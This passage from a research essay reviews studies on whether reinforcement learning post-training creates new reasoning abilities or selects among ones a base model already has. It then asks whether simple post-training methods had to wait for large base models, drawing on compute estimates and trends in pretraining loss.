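The researchers found something similar in Qwen3-4B, which they first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. On four levels of circuits too long for that method, the model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also used a shortcut that training had never shown or required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

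These problems were hard mainly because of the token limit, and the starting models might have solved many of them with a higher limit. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can combine steps the model can already perform into a new, shorter procedure, but not that it can supply a step the model lacks.

### When known skills combine

The other controlled studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model has only used separately. In Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, models that already knew individual string operations learned to apply them in sequence. The models could then handle longer sequences than those in training, and the skill carried over to a different task. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

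Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly helped a model choose between methods it already knew. They taught three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, backward, or either way at random, then applied reinforcement learning with longer puzzles. Accuracy on the longer puzzles rose from 47.0% to 95.7% for the version that knew both methods, mostly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The versions that knew only one method finished at 50.8% and 58.3%. Reinforcement learning also improved how well a model used a method it already knew, raising the backward-only version's accuracy from 38.9% to 96.0% on puzzles suited to working backward.

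They then tested puzzles with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning helped if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part puzzles. Otherwise, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

An exception in Qu's experiments suggests an explanation. Of three models that had mastered both operations in a string puzzle, two never learned to combine them. The third, Gemma-3-1B, had likewise solved none of the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, even with 64 attempts each, but it averaged 48% afterward. According to the training logs, Gemma had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes were apparently enough to start the learning, even though its pass@64 on the test problems was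 zero. Yuan's models may also have had a few early successes that Krishnamurthy's may have lacked.

Whether reinforcement learning appears to create abilities or select among existing ones can depend on the model's earlier training. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already 89% before reinforcement learning, so most of the gain was in pass@1.

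Training on separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved greatly on individual mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two of them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model. These are average scores for single answers, so they can't show whether the range of problems the models can solve grew.

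Cheng, Yin and colleagues conclude in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) that a model must master each skill separately before reinforcement learning can combine them. This requirement may be too strict, because some of Qu's models almost always failed one operation when tested on it alone, yet used it correctly within complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised these models' pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

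### What would separate selection from creation

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a nearly decisive test using the Countdown puzzle. The researchers removed every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, or a longer version of it, from the reinforcement learning data. The base model could write such expressions but hardly ever wrote them for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. After training on the other puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use these expressions.

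The number of samples makes this a strong comparison. Many studies give the base model 1,024 attempts per problem, while a training run may sample millions of answers across related problems and build on each small success. But even this result is open to interpretation, because the model already knew the pattern and learned when to use it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call selection.

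Stronger evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities would be a solution procedure that is absent from the pretraining data. The base model should fail to find this procedure in at least as many attempts as training used, and power sampling from the base should fail too. The trained model should find it in a few attempts, in several independent runs, with every step checked. Selection would be the better explanation if power sampling succeeded, or if the trained model solved only problems that the base already solved occasionally. The controlled studies meet several of these conditions, but on artificial tasks. Yue and colleagues used realistic problems but couldn't inspect the pretraining data.

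A developer with a weak base model can make progress without settling this question. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and reselecting problems as the model improves. Problems that were once too hard can then become usable for training. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning on early checkpoints raised pass@32 as well as pass@1, which suggests that the set of usable problems can grow even when pretraining has barely begun.

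## Whether simple post-training had to wait for large models

The main ingredients of R1-Zero are old. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO descends from, in 1992. Zhong, Xiong and Socher used a verifiable reward in *Seq2SQL* (2017), more than seven years before R1-Zero. They trained a network to turn questions into database queries, with a reward of 1 if the query returned the right result, −1 if the result was wrong and −2 if the query would not run.

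One explanation for the delay is that base models had to become large first. Another is that much smaller models would have been enough, but hardly anyone tried them.

### Methods that seemed to need a large model

Google's FLAN paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), is the best-known early evidence that simple post-training had to wait for large models. Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote dozens of language tasks as instructions, fine-tuned models on them, and tested the models on types of task they had held out. The tuned 137-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was given no examples. Tuning also improved a 68-billion-parameter model on the held-out tasks, but it made the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

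About six weeks after FLAN, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported that similar training, with a different architecture and more varied prompts, helped a model with only 3 billion parameters. So 8 billion parameters was a limit of FLAN's recipe rather than of instruction tuning in general.

Prompt tuning had a similar history. This method freezes the model and trains only a short list of vectors placed before the input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on smaller models but caught up at about 10 billion parameters, while training less than one twenty-thousandth as many parameters per task. Later that year, *P-Tuning v2* matched fine-tuning on models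 as small as 330 million parameters by adding trained vectors at every layer.

Lester and colleagues also varied how they prepared the base model. Their T5 models had learned to fill in gaps in text, so the researchers trained them further on ordinary next-token prediction. This helped at every size, but the largest model did well even without it. A larger model could evidently make up for less suitable pretraining, as some of the later mid-training results also suggest.

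Two years before LIMA, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on just 80 written answers about sensitive topics. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS)*, they report that the models' answers moved closer to the intended values and that the effect grew with model size.

The main concern with RLHF was that small models lost abilities. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the small models did worse on a range of standard tests, while the 13B and 52B models improved when tested without examples and did about as well as before when given some. But OpenAI's contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in the same year, so whether RLHF worked on a small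 model depended on the measure used.

All these results show that a larger model makes a simple method easier to get right. They are poor evidence for a minimum model size, because a modest change to the recipe moved the apparent minimum for both instruction tuning and prompt tuning.

### Learning from correct answers before R1-Zero

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is closer to R1-Zero. The researchers prompt a model with a few worked examples, and it writes out its reasoning for many questions. When it gets a question wrong, they give it the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads to that answer. They then fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that reached the correct answer, from both kinds of attempt, and repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

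With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and fine-tuning GPT-3, about 30 times as large, gave 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

GPT-2 could not improve by training on its own reasoning, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the initial model must be big enough to reason better than chance. That matches the coverage argument, but GPT-2 and GPT-J differ in more than size. GPT-J's training data included scientific papers, code and a large set of generated mathematics problems, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit.

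Two years later, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several reinforcement learning methods on Llama 2 models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. A method much like STaR did best in most cases and needed about as many samples as PPO, at most around a million. The trained models did not explore much beyond solutions that supervised fine-tuning already produced. Researchers were therefore already working on simple post-training, and limited exploration was a reasonable explanation for its modest results.

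Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, generalized from this kind of experience in *The Second Half* (2025). Reinforcement learning has an algorithm, an environment and whatever the agent knows beforehand, which Yao calls its priors. Researchers focused mostly on the algorithm for decades. OpenAI then built many environments and did very well at games, but its agents could not learn to use a computer or the web. Yao thinks they lacked the knowledge that language pretraining later supplied. Once agents have that knowledge and can reason in words as one of their actions, Yao writes, the "RL algorithm might be the most trivial part".

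Yao's own early attempt was an agent based on GPT-2 that played text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer what it learned to another.

The argument explains well why reinforcement learning without pretraining failed, but it leaves open how much pretraining is enough and whether the priors come from model size or from data. "Most trivial" is also too strong, given how much *DAPO* improved one base model's results by changing the training recipe.

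### The computation was affordable in 2020

The strongest reason to doubt that the method had to wait is the 1B model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, which improved under direct reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this checkpoint cost

6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days come to about 3.1 × 10²³, or 13,000 times as many.

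This comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning. The run went through about 80,000 questions up to ten times, generating 32 answers to each question on every pass. That makes as many as 25.6 million answers, nearly five times as many as R1-Zero's. If an answer averaged 200 tokens, the model generated more text in reinforcement learning than it was pretrained on. At roughly eight operations per parameter per token for generating an answer and learning from it, the run would have added 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. The total is still almost 5,000 times less than GPT-3's training compute.

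GPT-2 is a better comparison. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and the open copy of its training corpus holds about 9 billion tokens. Training GPT-2 on a single pass over that much text would take 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than the pretraining and reinforcement learning of the 1B checkpoint combined. OpenAI therefore had enough compute to run the whole experiment in 2019.

But 2019's text and training methods would have produced a worse model for the same money. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, close to the number used to train the 1B checkpoint. At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together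 they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

Matching the checkpoint with 2019's ingredients would take roughly 10²¹ operations, 44 times the compute used to train it. Training GPT-2 for one pass over its data would take a thirteenth of that, while GPT-3 took 300 times as much. The factor of 44 is rough because Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, not how well a model responds to reinforcement learning. They also compared collections of web text and did not study synthetic data.

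The results of Mao and colleagues give a more pessimistic estimate. Their 7B model, pretrained mainly on web text, did not improve substantially from training with correct rewards until it had been pretrained on 839 billion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²² operations. That is still only a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

At least the richest developers therefore had the compute in 2020, but they used it to train larger models on fewer tokens. OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published that year, recommended putting most additional compute into model size, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens. Training a 7B model on a trillion tokens would have looked wasteful until DeepMind revised the advice in 2022. Meta released such a model, the smallest LLaMA, in February 2023.

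Context length was a separate obstacle. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for a grade-school problem but not for R1-Zero's long solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit doubled from 32,768 tokens late in training. So the compute comparison applies more to GSM8K than to the kind of reasoning R1-Zero is known for.

### Who wrote the small model's training data

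The 1B model was trained on data from much larger models. The Allen Institute for AI's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the DOLMino mix contains about 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics. About 6.5 billion of them come from TinyGSM, 12.3 million GSM8K-style problems that GPT-3.5 wrote and solved and another model turned into conversations. Another 3.9 billion come from synthetic textbooks. Models or programs produced about 99% of the mathematics.

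Models also influenced the choice of web pages. The largest part of the mix comes from DCLM, a collection filtered by a classifier whose training examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes-2.5, which consists mainly of GPT-4 answers.

*TinyGSM* (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3B model on such data without any reinforcement learning and used a second 1.3B model to choose among its answers. Together they scored 81.5% on GSM8K, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5, which had written the data. After 4 billion tokens of training, the 1B checkpoint had probably been trained on about half a billion tokens of this material, so it was far better prepared for GSM8K than its 2% starting score suggests.

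The questions for reinforcement learning had a similar origin. Bansal and colleagues cite the first version of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct in their text but name the second in their tables. They probably used the second, because their run had 80,000 questions and the first version reused the training questions from GSM8K, which has only about 7,500. The second version also has about 14 million solutions to 600,000 questions, which matches the 23 solutions per question in the paper. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct generated the second version's new questions, and the dataset's creators chose the answers by majority vote among the model's solutions.

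A very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote roughly nine in ten of the questions and their answer keys. Meta reports that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times as many as GPT-3 and 1.6 million times as many as the 1B checkpoint. The additional mathematics data that later made direct reinforcement learning competitive on MATH also relied on a language model. Its largest source, with 5.6 billion tokens, reproduces a collection of web pages that a language model had rewritten.

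Anyone who trains a small model today can use the output of large ones, which nobody could do in 2020. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match a level of capability that has already been reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, the 13,000-fold difference would appear in two to three and a half years. Such figures describe the compute needed to catch up, and reaching a capability first takes much more.

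So large models may have been needed to make the data, even though the method could run without them. But human-written text might also have been enough. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google researchers continued training an 8B model on 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The resulting model, the smallest Minerva, scored 16.2% on GSM8K, up from 4.1% before this training. At that accuracy, up to 94% of GRPO groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer.

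Minerva's developers did not try reinforcement learning on it, so this is only a calculation. It suggests that large models mostly made concentrated, good mathematical text cheap to produce, and that a determined developer could have prepared a base model from human writing by 2022, at greater cost. Nobody seems to have published the cleanest test, which would be to pretrain the same 1B model entirely on text from before 2020 and then apply the same reinforcement learning with GSM8K's original questions.

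### Were there suitable problems to train and test on?

A lack of benchmarks explains only a little of the delay. Researchers released AQuA, a set of about 100,000 algebra problems with answers, in 2017. Its problems are multiple choice with five options, so a random guess earns the full reward one time in five. MATH appeared in March 2021 and GSM8K in October of that year, and both have answers that a program can check. AIME problems are decades old. Zeng and colleagues needed only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, so enough problems for a simple run have existed since late 2021.

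Chat was harder to test because, until GPT-4 became available as a judge in 2023, researchers had to pay people to compare answers. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, but a university group would have struggled to pay for comparisons of dozens of small training sets.

### Premature, unimpressive or overlooked

Reinforcement learning applied directly to older base models might have failed, worked too weakly for anyone to care, or worked well, in which case researchers overlooked it. Which of these is true depends on the year and on how hard the problems are.

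Simple post-training would probably have failed with GPT-2, and on competition problems with most base models from before 2024. STaR could not get started with GPT-2. Mistral-7B, a model from September 2023, scored 0.2% on AIME after Zeng and colleagues trained it with a 2025 recipe. DeepSeek's small models also failed on that test, although Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, later succeeded.

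If this is the usual pattern, a simple method can become powerful without anyone improving it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations whose benefit is small or negative at low compute and grows with scale. A developer who tests such a method on a small model will discard it, and capability can then rise abruptly when someone tries it again on a stronger base model. A negative post-training result on a weak base model may therefore not hold on a stronger one. Developers can anticipate the rise, however, by measuring pass@k on successive base models to see whether correct answers are becoming more common.

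For grade-school mathematics in 2021 and 2022, the method would probably have worked but drawn little attention. The paper that introduced GSM8K reported about 33% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, and 55% when a second model chose among 100 of its answers. By comparison, 18% from the best of several runs on a 1B model would have looked weak. STaR reached 10.7% in the same year that PaLM, Google's largest model, reached about 57% with eight worked examples in its prompt. Anyone with access to a large model had little reason to pursue reinforcement learning on a small one.

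In this case, simple ideas raise capability gradually. The early results are public and weak, and they improve as the base models do, much as in the smooth curves that Tan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues fitted. Outsiders have time to notice the progress if they track how quickly weak results improve.

By late 2023, simple post-training could fairly be called overlooked. The recipe that failed on AIME raised the same Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K without worked solutions. This could have been done 16 months before R1-Zero, since the base model and the problems were already available. DeepSeek came very close in February 2024, when *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO and a suitable 7B base. But its researchers fine-tuned the model on 776,000 examples before reinforcement learning brought it to 88.2% on GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues later skipped the fine-tuning and reached 78.5%,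 so a team that wanted the best score had no obvious reason to leave it out.

LIMA, by contrast, appeared in May 2023, only three months after its base.

The most worrying possibility for anyone trying to predict jumps in capability is that developers have overlooked an idea, because unused ability then builds up in every base model already released. Once someone finds the idea, all those models can improve at once, including downloaded copies. Each base model still limits how much it can improve, as Mistral-7B's result on AIME shows.

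The arrival of reasoning models partly fits this pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The base model evidently had room for a large improvement. OpenAI has not published o3's recipe, which may have been expensive and complicated, so o3 isn't a clear example of a simple, inexpensive method.

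Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds faster progress around the time these models appeared, but notes that developers adopted more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and visible chains of reasoning in the same few months. One of its four measures, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. The new methods may therefore have raised capability suddenly on the tasks developers trained for and much less on others.

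A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The commenter suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If base models had to cross a threshold first, companies with comparable base models should have sped up at about the same time. The gap of a year suggests that know-how and priorities mattered more. The data are sparse, however, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research.

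### Falling pretraining loss as a coming test

A better test may be under way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models, which is in effect how badly they predict text they have not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. This is close to Yao's view of priors and to the superficial alignment hypothesis, though Pachocki does not use the word "superficial".

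Pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Small drops in loss add up over an answer. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce a steady flow of new results in open mathematics at around 0.76, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 40% to 47%. For a passage of 100 tokens, the typical probability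 rises by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3 million. A drop in loss of that size would take nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about a year at the new one.

If simple post-training needs strong base models, it should start to work on more tasks soon as bases improve. Software agents are the obvious test case, because developers in 2026 still trained them on tens of billions of tokens of examples. A company could post-train each of its bases twice, once with a fixed minimal recipe and once with its full pipeline, and plot the performance gap against pretraining loss. If the gap shrank as loss fell, that would support the view that strong bases make long pipelines unnecessary. If it stayed the same or grew, better bases would be helping complicated methods at least as much as simple ones. Only the companies that own the bases can run this test, and none has reported doing so.

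The loss figures come from a small held-out set of OpenAI's own code, so they may not generalize to other kinds of text. If OpenAI's models wrote some of that code, newer models from the same family might also predict it unusually well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts that it is.

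Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent drop was largely catching up. The base models are better either way, so the cause has little bearing on what simple methods need, but it greatly affects how many more such drops to expect.

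Before the drop, OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the base sets a fixed level of ability and post-training only reveals it quickly, because post-training kept producing gains for three years on bases with similar loss. However, bases with similar loss can still differ in other ways, since two that predict OpenAI's code equally well may have been trained on very different amounts of worked mathematics.

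Open models allow a rough estimate of how much improvement comes from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares reasoning models whose bases predict text equally well. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Some of that progress may come from distillation, in which case the gains depended on another company's stronger base model. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not apply to closed models.

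Pachocki's proposal could provide a second test. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, so bases would stay about equally strong while post-training continued to change. If capability kept rising at about half the usual speed, as Ivanov's estimate implies, existing bases must still have a good deal of ability that no one has found a way to use.
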